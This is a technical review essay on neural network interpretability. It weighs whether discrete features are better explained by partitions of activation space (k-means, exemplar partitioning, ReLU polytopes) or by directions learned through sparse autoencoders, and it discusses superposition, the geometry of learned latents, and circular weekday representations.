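# Whether partitions of activation space explain the discrete features of neural networks

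## Activations, features and partitions

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned and how it uses that information. They study these intermediate lists to find out which properties of the input each one records, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a picture contains a dog's snout. The most common approach assumes that each property has its own direction in the space of possible lists, and that each list is a sum of a few such directions. A smaller body of work divides the space into regions and looks at which region a list falls in. Whether the two approaches conflict depends on what the regions are supposed to do.

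### Activations and features

An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer of a network for one token or input. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit. An activation with n numbers is a point in an n-dimensional activation space, where distances between points can be measured. This space usually has many dimensions. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 768 numbers per image from one vision model and 1,536 per sentence from a text model.

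In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, much of this research looks at the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The idea goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A set of reading notes on it, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), gives the two steps of one block as

x_{i+1} = x_i + Σ_h h(x_i)

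x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1})

where each h is an attention head, which brings in information from other tokens, and m is a small network that works on each token separately. The stream is therefore literally a sum, and that makes it tempting to think of its contents as a sum too. But the terms in these equations are the outputs of network components. That the stream is also a sum of *features* is a further claim, and it needs its own evidence.

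A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, though the word has never had an agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used it for the interpretable properties they saw neurons and directions respond to, from curves in an image to whether a word is singular or plural. They considered three working definitions and wrote with one in mind, but advised against getting attached to it.

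Features can be discrete, graded or categorical. Whether the phrase "social security" occurs in a text is a discrete feature, because the phrase is either present or absent. The height of an object is a graded feature, because it varies by degree. Whether an object is blue, red or yellow is a categorical feature, which breaks down into discrete features, one per category. All three examples come from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023).

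Sparsity is separate from discreteness and concerns only how often a feature is present. A feature for mentions of one particular famous person is sparse, because almost no text mentions that person. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) defines a sparse feature as one that is non-zero on a small fraction of the data, and a discrete feature as one that takes the value 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise. A feature can have one property without the other. The artificial features that Elhage and colleagues fed to their toy networks were zero most of the time in the sparse settings and otherwise took any value between 0 and 1, so they were sparse but graded. "Written in English" is close to discrete but not sparse in a mostly English collection of texts. No one knows how common sparse features are in real networks.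 *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) assumes sparsity for its theory but notes that the evidence leaves open whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse.

### Partitions, Voronoi cells and k-means

A partition divides activation space into regions such that every activation lies in exactly one of them, boundaries aside. One simple way to make a partition is to choose some reference points μ₁, …, μ_k and send each activation to the nearest. The result is a Voronoi partition, and the region belonging to μ_i is

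C_i = {x : ‖x − μ_i‖² < ‖x − μ_j‖² for all j ≠ i}.

Expanding the squares cancels the ‖x‖² terms and reduces the condition to 2(μ_j − μ_i)·x < ‖μ_j‖² − ‖μ_i‖². This test is linear in x, so the border between two neighbouring regions is flat. The disagreement between directions and regions is therefore not simply one between linear and non-linear methods. A Voronoi partition is distinctive because it assigns each activation to exactly one reference point, the nearest.

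The standard way to choose the reference points is k-means clustering. Given a set of activations and a number k, it looks for k regions R_i and k centres ν_i that make

Σ_i Σ_{x in R_i} ‖x − ν_i‖²

as small as possible. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, state the form of the solution: each centre is the mean of the activations in its region (the region mean), and the regions are the Voronoi cells of those centres. In practice a program starts from guessed centres, assigns every activation to the nearest, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats until little changes. That finds a good solution but not necessarily the best one. The method copes with large collections. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, ran k-means on 4 million activations from language models to get starting centres for a more elaborate method with up to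 32,000 regions.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses real activations, called exemplars, as reference points instead of means. The method processes activations one at a time. If a new activation lies within a set distance of an existing exemplar, it joins the nearest exemplar's region. Otherwise, it becomes the exemplar of a new region. The user chooses the distance, and the number of regions then depends on the data.

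Such a method can miss a feature, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer holds only two numbers. The feature "red" adds 3 to the first and the feature "French" adds 1 to the second, so four equally common kinds of input land at (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). With two regions, k-means prefers to split the inputs by red, because the squared distances to the centres, taking one point of each kind, then add up to 1, compared with 9 for a split by French. Each region therefore holds French and non-French inputs in equal parts. With four regions, each kind of input gets its own region, and one can read off both features, but "French" corresponds to two regions together.

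### Sparse autoencoders

The leading method on the side of directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. It works in two steps. For an activation x with n numbers it first computes a code z with d numbers, where d is usually much larger than n, and from the code it computes a reconstruction x̂:

z = ρ(W_enc x + b_enc)

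x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are vectors of constants, and ρ is a simple non-linear function that sets many entries of the code z to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The corresponding column of W_dec is the latent's direction, and the entry's value is the amount of that direction in the sum. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary, and they use the same word for the set of regions in a method like Rumbelow's.

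Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make a loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The squared error is smaller when the reconstruction is closer to the input. S(z) is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, and λ is its weight. The function ρ can be ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Whether a latent is active then depends only on its own score, so sparsity has to come from the penalty. Another choice is TopK, which keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. At most K latents can then be active, which makes the penalty unnecessary, but a latent with a positive score can be set to zero because others have higher scores.

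A ReLU autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct all four points of the red-and-French example. One latent has the direction (1, 0) and takes the value 3 for red inputs, and the other has the direction (0, 1) and takes the value 1 for French inputs. Both are active at (3, 1). k-means can be written in the same form if the code must contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, and the columns of W_dec are the region means. It therefore uses only one column for each input, while the autoencoder can add several. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between methods that treat a concept as a direction and those that treat it as a set of points.

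An autoencoder with d greater than n can learn more directions than the space has dimensions. This is useful if the superposition hypothesis is right and networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

Latents are graded, so it is unclear when a discrete feature counts as present. *Codebook Features* (2023) gives the example of a feature with a magnitude of 0.52 on some input. A higher value might mean that the network is more confident, or that the input has more of the property. In practice people choose a cut-off, which affects how often a feature is counted as present. To measure how often features occur in documents, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, counted a latent as present on a token only when its value exceeded the 80th percentile of its own non-zero values.

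Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained autoencoders whose latents could only be 0 or 1. This made the latents easier to interpret, but it worsened reconstruction and produced more latents that were active extremely often and made no sense. When the interpretability scores were adjusted for how often latents fire, ordinary graded latents scored slightly higher than binary ones. However, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, report that a network for 3D objects encodes discrete features rather than continuous ones. A yes-or-no property of the input is therefore not necessarily represented by a yes-or-no value in the activation, and whether it is may vary between networks.

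### Three readings of the question

The question "Do partitions of activation space explain discrete features?" has at least three meanings, and people who disagree about the answer sometimes have different meanings in mind.

On reading (a), the claim is that each discrete feature has a region of activation space where it is present. This is nearly trivial, because any procedure that sorts activations into yes and no divides the space into two regions. In the example, the line where the first number equals 1.5 is the boundary for red, and the line where the second equals 0.5 is the boundary for French. The claim could fail only if inputs with and without the feature produced identical activations, and then the network would not represent the feature at that layer.

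This is all compatible with the view that features are directions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, call the region where a latent is active its receptive field. For a ReLU latent, this is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a TopK latent, it is a union of pyramid-shaped pieces. Whether a feature's region has such a convenient shape is not trivial. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can isolate a concept if and only if the convex hull of the concept's examples does not meet the convex hull of everything else, boundary included. (The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains it and has no dents or holes.) A concept whose examples sit in the middle of all the others still has a region, but a single flat boundary cannot separate it from the rest.

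Reading (b) makes the much stronger claim that a single coarse partition, shared by all features, determines which of them are present. A coarse partition has few regions compared with the number of feature combinations that occur. Taken strictly, the claim is impossible, because activations with different features must lie in different regions for the region to identify their features correctly, so a partition that never errs needs at least one region per combination. Twenty discrete features that vary freely have 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Sparsity reduces the number of combinations, but 1,000 features with at most three present at a time still allow more than 166 million, though real data would contain only some of them. Any defensible version of (b) must therefore be approximate. The region might identify the most prominent features, or identify most features correctly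 most of the time, which may be enough for many purposes.

Rumbelow's method is the clearest example of a shared partition. Every activation belongs to exactly one region, and she labels regions by their dominant features. On one layer of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B-it, her partitions ranged from 226 to 18,674 regions, depending on the distance chosen. She acknowledges that the number of regions multiplies as they shrink. Suppose the activation at a colour word has a strong colour feature, a weaker one for the language of the sentence and a still weaker one for grammatical role. A coarse partition may have one region per colour, with French and English together. A finer partition splits each colour by language, and an even finer one also splits by grammatical role. Ten colours, two languages and five grammatical roles would then produce 100 regions, whereas a list of directions needs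 17 entries.

A reader of Rumbelow's forum post *An Introduction to Exemplar Partitioning* (2026) proposed a strict test: a region captures a concept only if it contains every activation that expresses the concept and no others. The reader worried that one region might group happiness with yellow and sunshine while another grouped it with delicious and tasty. Both regions would exclude sadness, but neither would pass the test. Rumbelow replied that the network might really have two representations of happiness, in which case merging them would be tidier but wrong. That's possible, but the same split would also appear if the network had a single happiness direction and the clusters depended on whatever else was in the activation, as happened with French above, so the split alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

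Reading (c) is a claim about the network rather than the description. On this reading, something in the network's later layers changes at the borders of the regions or stays nearly the same inside them. The two main candidates are polytopes, which are defined by the network's units, and stable regions, which are defined by its outputs. k-means groups activations only by where they lie, without using any information about what the next layer does with them.

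The serious dispute is about (b) and (c), and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Suppose the four points above feed into a next layer with a single unit that computes ReLU(x₂ − 0.5), where x₂ is the second number. The unit ignores red and starts to respond where x₂ passes 0.5, so the only border this network uses is between French and not French. Two-region k-means draws its border between red and not red. Its regions would predict red perfectly, even though the network makes no use of that division. The reverse can also happen, since a network may treat thousands of tiny regions differently without any of them corresponding to a feature a person could name. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, an early argument for regions of this kind, describes its clustering as "non-decompositional", which means that a small region may have a single meaning, but that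 meaning can be a combination of features.

The two claims call for different experiments. To test for a shared coarse partition, researchers can measure how well region membership predicts features on inputs not used to build the partition. To test for regions whose boundaries affect the network's behaviour, they have to change activations and observe the output. If pushing an activation towards a region's mean changes the output, that suggests that the direction of the push mattered, but the boundary may still be only a product of the clustering algorithm. To show that the boundary itself matters, researchers would have to compare the effects of equal-sized steps within a region and across its boundary.

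## The case that features are directions

The claim that features are directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. It bundles several claims together, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, set out four assumptions behind sparse autoencoders. A network computes many features from its input. Each feature has a single direction d_i in activation space. The network represents features by adding them up, so an activation has the form

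x = Σ_i f_i d_i

where f_i is the amount of feature i. And on any one input, nearly all of the f_i are zero. The hypothesis proper consists of one direction per feature, addition, and sparsity.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. The hypothesis is true of a layer if there are many more directions than dimensions, if every two directions have a cosine similarity between −ε and ε for some small ε, and if each activation is a sum of at most k directions, where k is far smaller than the total number of directions. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

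Superposition explains how a network can have more feature directions than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that a real network noisily simulates an imaginary one that is much larger and very sparse, and that would represent the same features without overlap.

The oldest support comes from word embeddings, the vectors that early language software learned for single words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Researchers have since found single directions in language models for the state of an Othello board, the truth of a statement, and the latitude and longitude of places. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) review this work in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* and find it convincing, although they argue that not every feature has just one direction.

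### More directions than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for at most n directions that all meet at right angles. It has room for far more if the angles only have to be close to right angles.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension n, as random directions show. Two random vectors of length 1 have a dot product that averages zero and is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.036 when n is 768. The chance that its size exceeds a tolerance δ is at most 2e^(−nδ²/2). N random directions form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed the tolerance is below N²e^(−nδ²/2). If N is at most e^(nδ²/4), this expected number is less than one, so at least one choice of N directions has no pairs that exceed the tolerance. Doubling n squares this limit on N. Engels and colleagues give a bound of the same form,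 e^(Cnδ²) for some constant C, which they take from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

With 2,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.2, the random argument guarantees about 485 million directions. With a tolerance of 0.1, it guarantees only 148, fewer than the 2,000 that exact right angles provide. The "exponentially many" guaranteed directions can therefore be few when the tolerance is tight, though the number that actually fit can be far higher. Fel and colleagues used a numerical optimiser to spread 32,000 directions as evenly as they could in 768 dimensions, and the worst pair had a cosine similarity of 0.066, an angle of about 86 degrees. Among 32,000 random directions, the worst pair would have a similarity of a little over 0.2.

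### What interference costs

The obvious way to read feature i from an activation is to take the dot product with its direction, which has length 1:

d_i·x = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} f_j (d_i·d_j)

The first term is the correct value, and the rest is interference from other features that are present. If k features are present at strength 1 and their directions are random, the interference on an absent feature is typically about √(k/n) in n dimensions. In 768 dimensions that is 0.10 for eight features, so a cut-off at 0.5 would rarely misclassify a feature. For 200 features it is 0.51, and about a sixth of absent features would appear to be present. The hypothesis therefore includes sparsity, because without it the directions might still fit into the space, but neither a researcher nor the next layer could read the features reliably.

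A non-linear reader does better. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues squeeze a list of features f into a smaller vector x and try to recover it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the equations:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW measure the interference between each pair. With five features, two dimensions and little sparsity, such a network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. With enough sparsity, it stores all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

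In the pentagon, if one feature is present at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Setting b to −0.31 and applying ReLU turns all four false readings into zero and leaves the true one at 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off, in which the decoder suppresses small interference but also shrinks the real values. The decoder fails if two features that aren't neighbours are both present at strength 1. Their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of the feature between them, so the decoder outputs that third feature and neither of the real ones. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, this affects only about one in a hundred of the inputs that have any feature.

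How much width superposition saves therefore depends on how the features are decoded. Shi and colleagues consider two sparse features stored in one dimension. As the features get rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. In theoretical models, a single linear map that recovers every combination of present features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number present. Slower methods that search for the sparsest explanation need a width that is only linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. Computing with features can also take more width than storing them. For some families of yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute every task needs to be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. The huge numbers in the packing argument are limits on storage, and a working network may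 fall well short of them.

### Twenty features as twenty cuts

The number of feature combinations rules out an exact coarse partition, and it also supports the view that features are directions. Suppose a layer has 20 independent on/off features, each present on half of the inputs and each represented by its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. Those 20 directions describe every activation exactly, while a partition needs 1,048,576 regions, one for each combination of features.

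Yet the directions produce the same regions. Each feature divides the space in two, here along the flat boundary where d_i·x = 0.5. A second feature divides both halves again, which makes four regions, and a third makes eight. All 20 cuts together produce the full set of regions, and a string of 20 yes-or-no answers, one for each cut, identifies each region. Someone who believes that features are directions can accept all these regions and describe them more briefly by listing the 20 cuts instead of every region.

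Ten million activations would put only about ten in each region, but would provide about five million examples with each feature and five million without it. Twenty cuts also handle combinations that never occurred in the data, which a list of observed regions would omit. A coarse partition needs fewer regions but loses detail. For example, 32 regions that cut along five of the features would identify those five and reproduce a quarter of the variance, but would identify the other 15 no better than chance.

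The argument depends on two assumptions built into the toy example, one of which is that the features are independent. If the 20 features were 20 languages and each text had exactly one, 20 regions would represent them as well as 20 directions. Features in real networks presumably fall somewhere between independent and mutually exclusive, and how far the counting argument applies depends on how freely they combine.

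The toy example's other assumption, that each feature adds the same vector whatever else is present, matters more. If "French" pushed the activation one way in a legal text and another way in a recipe, a single flat boundary might no longer pick it out, and each context might need its own description. So the count shows how economical directions would be if features add up in this way, but whether they do is an empirical question.

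### How learned directions lie

Most measurements of feature geometry use the directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned. These measurements can test whether the learned directions are nearly orthogonal and evenly spread, but the existence of those directions is poor evidence that the network uses directions, because an autoencoder returns them whatever the network is doing. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

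Fel and colleagues compared learned directions with the ideal most directly. They trained an autoencoder on activations from DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels. The autoencoder was trained using 1.4 million images and had 32,000 latents in 768 dimensions. Eight latents were active per token, which is mostly a small patch of the image, and the autoencoder reproduced more than 88% of the variance. They then compared its directions with random ones and with the evenly spread set described above. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, but high similarities were more common than in either comparison set. Some directions formed small, tight clusters, and a few dimensions accounted for much more of the total spread than others. Directions useful for the same task, such as finding the outlines of objects, were more alike than directions in general.

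To make training runs agree better with each other, the team required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. They approximated those activations with 128,000 k-means centres. This requirement may have contributed to the crowding, because such averages can point only where activations already lie.

Li and colleagues found a similar unevenness in a language model. They studied an autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with about 16,000 latents, 41 of them active on an average token. The eigenvalues of the directions' covariance matrix fell off as a power law, whereas directions spread evenly would have given eigenvalues of broadly similar size. The slope was −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. The activations themselves showed the pattern much more weakly, so it may partly result from how the autoencoder learned its directions.

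They also tested whether latents that are active together point in similar directions. Using 50,000 documents, they grouped the latents by how often they were active in the same block of 256 tokens, then grouped them separately by cosine similarity. When they split the latents into two groups by co-occurrence, one group was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. The two kinds of grouping matched each other more closely than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier that predicted a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction beat one given random directions by 74 standard deviations.

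These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the link is. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between how much latents were active together and how similar their directions were. They add that any method that rebuilds activations as sums may produce some positive correlation by construction. Li and colleagues' controls, shuffled labels and random directions, don't rule out that possibility.

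The clusters favour neither regions nor directions, because they group *latents*, whereas the partitions at issue group *activations*. One activation can contain directions from several clusters at once. The clusters do count against the picture of thousands of unrelated directions spread as far apart as possible, but defenders of directions can give up that picture without changing much else in their view. Toy networks tend to spread directions evenly when their features are independent, and the features of real text are far from independent. An activation can still be a sum of related features whose directions partly overlap, although either those features interfere with each other more or the network makes use of the overlap.

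A third result from Li and colleagues concerns whether features add. If "capital of" is a fixed step through activation space, then the step from Austria to Vienna should match the step from Switzerland to Bern. They first searched the autoencoder's directions for such matching steps and found mostly noise. Part of the problem, they found, was that the model's early-layer activations reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. When they used linear discriminant analysis to project out such distractions, the steps matched much better. This result favours directions, because it would be expected if length and meaning each added their own contribution to the activations. The support is modest, because linear discriminant analysis looks for the projection that makes the chosen groups tight, so some improvement was inevitable.

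### Latents in opposite pairs

Some latents are active far more often than sparsity would suggest. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied those active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Many turned out to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. To measure this, the researchers compared each latent i with every other latent j on both its encoder vector, which detects it, and its decoder vector, which is the direction it adds:

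s_i = max_{j≠i} [cos(enc_i, enc_j) · cos(dec_i, dec_j)]

The score is close to 1 when another latent is opposite on both counts. Two near-copies would also score highly, but the team found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and for two autoencoder designs.

This is probably because a latent in these autoencoders can't be negative, so a quantity that extends in both directions along a line needs one latent for each direction. DINOv2 has similar pairs, and Fel and colleagues give examples with opposite meanings, such as a white shirt and a black shirt, or a person on the left and a person on the right.

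Toy networks can also put two features at opposite ends of one line, but they do this to save space, by making two unrelated features share a dimension. This works only when the two rarely occur together. Two features that each appear on a third of all tokens would often clash unless they excluded each other. A single quantity that can be positive or negative therefore explains the frequent pairs better.

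To check whether the frequent latents were an artifact of the autoencoder, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace those latents spanned from the layer 25 activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no frequent latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder still learned frequent ones. The frequent latents therefore come from something in the activations. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, some affect how spread out the model's next-word predictions are, and others promote words that begin with a certain letter.

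The pairs support the view that features are directions, because a line with two ends is about as close to a literal direction as possible, though cutting it at the midpoint also gives the simplest possible partition. But the pairs also count against the view, because features active on 10% or more of tokens aren't sparse. A defender can accept a few dense features alongside many sparse ones and still claim that features add, since a few large, constantly present directions can occupy dimensions that other features barely use.

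Some pairs are harder to reconcile with the idea that a direction means the same thing everywhere. In the middle layers, some frequent directions seem to have no fixed meaning. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team steered the model by adding one or the other direction to its activations, and a second language model judged which topic the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge called about 4% of cases unclear when it had examples from the same text, and 71% when the examples came from other texts. The direction had a real effect, but its meaning depended on the context. Methods with separate local subspaces try to capture this sort of dependence. Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

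### Features that need a plane

Days of the week are the standard challenge to the claim that every feature has one direction. The days form a cycle, so arranging them along a line separates at least one pair of neighbors, such as Sunday and Monday. A circle keeps all neighbors together, but it needs two dimensions.

Engels and colleagues first had to define when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional features. They call a feature reducible if its parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or if it is a mixture of parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it in either way. In practice, they measured how close each candidate came to meeting this definition.

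To find candidates, they grouped an autoencoder's latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the combined measure of irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in the larger Mistral 7B.

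A circle in a plot may play no part in the computation, so the researchers intervened on it. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They then moved the activation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. When they placed the activation elsewhere in the plane, the predicted day depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so finding circles in a plot is not enough to show that a model can do this arithmetic.

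The circles are evidence against the claim that each feature is a single direction, but not against the claim that activations are sums of features. Engels and colleagues agree. They call the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and they propose a revised hypothesis in which an activation is a sum of many sparse features, each with a small subspace instead of a single direction. The packing argument still applies, but the number of features they can guarantee will fit falls quickly as the subspaces grow, because the exponent falls with the square of the subspace dimension. They also found few interpretable multi-dimensional features beyond dates, and couldn't tell whether others are rare or their method misses them.

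Individual latents are poorly suited to features that occupy a plane. When Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten latents on points around an artificial circle, its directions spread out around the circle and only some were active at each point. On a circle, a dictionary of directions therefore behaves rather like a set of regions. No set of directions was more natural than the others, which is one reason two training runs may disagree. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports the same fragmentation for curved structures in real models, where many partly redundant latents each cover a small patch. It concludes that researchers should interpret groups of latents together.

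Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the weekday circle is a continuous feature. They fitted a closed curve through the average activation for each day in Llama-3.1-8B and moved activations around it at layer 2. Activations in later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They also measured how strongly a small push at layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was weakest at seven points on the curve, one for each day, and these weak regions extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. Part of this pattern came from the model's output scores for the names of the days, but a weaker version remained without them.

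The gaps between the days didn't seem to represent anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation stayed near one day's angle and moved towards the centre of the circle.

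The seven separate states fit the view that features are regions, but each state is also a direction from the centre, with a length that reflects confidence. The same study also tested addition unusually directly. It used tens of thousands of web excerpts that ended in a day, with seven versions of each that differed only in the day. In the plane of the circle, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart, so fixed regions in that plane would often have picked the wrong day. Subtracting the average of the seven versions from each version reduced the scatter to 0.23 and produced seven clean clusters. The preceding text had mostly moved all seven days together, with some change of scale and hardly any rotation.

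That is close to what the hypothesis requires. The context adds one vector and the day adds another, and the day's vector stays much the same across contexts. The weekday is a single feature with seven mutually exclusive values, so this result provides little evidence about features that combine more freely. For weekdays, though, discrete states are compatible with addition, and the regions become visible only after the rest of the sum is removed.

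### Sums of regions

Fel and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the uneven geometry of DINOv2. They propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which the basic units are landmarks in activation space called archetypes. The archetypes come in groups, and an activation is the sum of one weighted average from each active group, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The activation for a patch showing a rabbit might add an average from a group of animals to one from a group of positions and one from a group of depths. All possible averages within a group form a convex region. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum of these regions, which is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each region.

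The proposal has a plausible mechanism. An attention head outputs an average of value vectors, using nonnegative weights that sum to one, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. One attention layer therefore produces a sum of points from convex regions. But the network computes new values for every image, so the regions change with the image, while the hypothesis requires one set of archetypes for the whole layer. The proof shows that the geometry is possible, but not that the layer has a fixed set of archetypes.

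Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence. A straight line between two activations soon leaves the area where real activations lie, while a path made of short steps between neighbours stays close to it. Weighted averages of about ten archetypes per image rebuilt the patches as well as the autoencoder did. The archetypes also tended to be active in groups. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the archetypes are fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, say that other geometries could produce the same patterns, and decline to claim that it contradicts the linear hypothesis. They also prove that activations alone generally don't determine the regions, since different sets of regions can have the same sum.

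If the hypothesis is right, regions describe a single concept better, but concepts still combine by addition. The hypothesis does not support a single coarse partition, because a few archetypes can produce a very large number of combinations. Twenty groups of two archetypes each would have 40 archetypes but 1,048,576 ways to choose one from each group. The earlier toy model is nearly an example. If its features could take any value from 0 to 1, its activations would fill a 20-dimensional cube, which is the Minkowski sum of 20 line segments.

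The two hypotheses differ most clearly over what happens when someone pushes an activation a long way. On the simplest linear view, adding more of a feature's vector adds more of the feature, without limit. An archetype is a specific location, so pushing an activation past it should add nothing and may do harm. Fel and colleagues cite studies in which the effect of steering levelled off or reversed at high strengths. A defender of directions can answer that features have a normal range and that any network may misbehave outside it. Since both accounts predict problems at extreme strengths, a useful experiment would have to stay within the normal range and test whether the effect depends on how far the activation has moved or on how close it is to an archetype.

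## The case that the network itself divides the space

Polytopes and stable regions are the two main candidates for regions that belong to the network itself. Anyone who has the weights can compute the polytopes, but researchers can find stable regions only by perturbing activations and measuring how the output changes.

### How ReLU units cut the space

A ReLU unit is on when the weighted sum of its inputs, w·x + b, is positive, and off otherwise. The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary between the two states. In a layer with N units, the N boundaries divide the space into polytopes, and no unit switches on or off within a polytope.

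This makes the layer simple within each polytope. Let D(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at x and a 0 for every unit that is off. The layer and the linear map after it then compute

f(x) = W₂ D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

D(x) stays the same throughout a polytope, so f is a single affine function there (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). Crossing a boundary changes one entry of D(x), which gives a different affine function. Later layers add more boundaries, which bend where they meet those of earlier layers.

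In the red-and-French example, suppose the next layer has two units, ReLU(x₁ − 1.5) and ReLU(x₂ − 0.5). They cut the plane into four polytopes, one for each kind of input. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, the units' states are 10 for red, 01 for French and 11 for both, so each state lists the features present. This works only because each boundary separates the inputs by a single feature. Two boundaries at other angles would also make four polytopes, but the units' states might not match any feature.

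*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, by Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues, calls such a list of states a spline code. If layers L to L+K have M units in total, the code is a string of M ones and zeros. It identifies a region in the input space of layer L. It also describes a path through the following layers, because it lists the units that pass a signal on. The codes of polytopes that share a boundary differ in one digit. The number of digits in which two codes differ, the Hamming distance, is therefore a measure of how differently the network transforms two activations, though a rough one because some units have larger weights than others. Many language models use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, which blurs the boundaries, so researchers usually count a unit in these models as on when its value is positive.

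Individual polytopes are far too small to be features. N cuts in n dimensions can produce at most

Σ_{i=0}^{n} C(N, i)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cuts out of N. For 3,072 units that read 768 numbers, the size of one block in GPT2-small, this limit is above 10⁷⁰⁰. Real data reach only a tiny part of that, but still a great many. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted the on/off patterns that 220,738 samples produced in a two-layer transformer with 256 working units in each layer's MLP, the small network that processes each token separately. There were 67,313 patterns in the first layer and 145,834 in the second, or about 3.3 and 1.5 samples per pattern.

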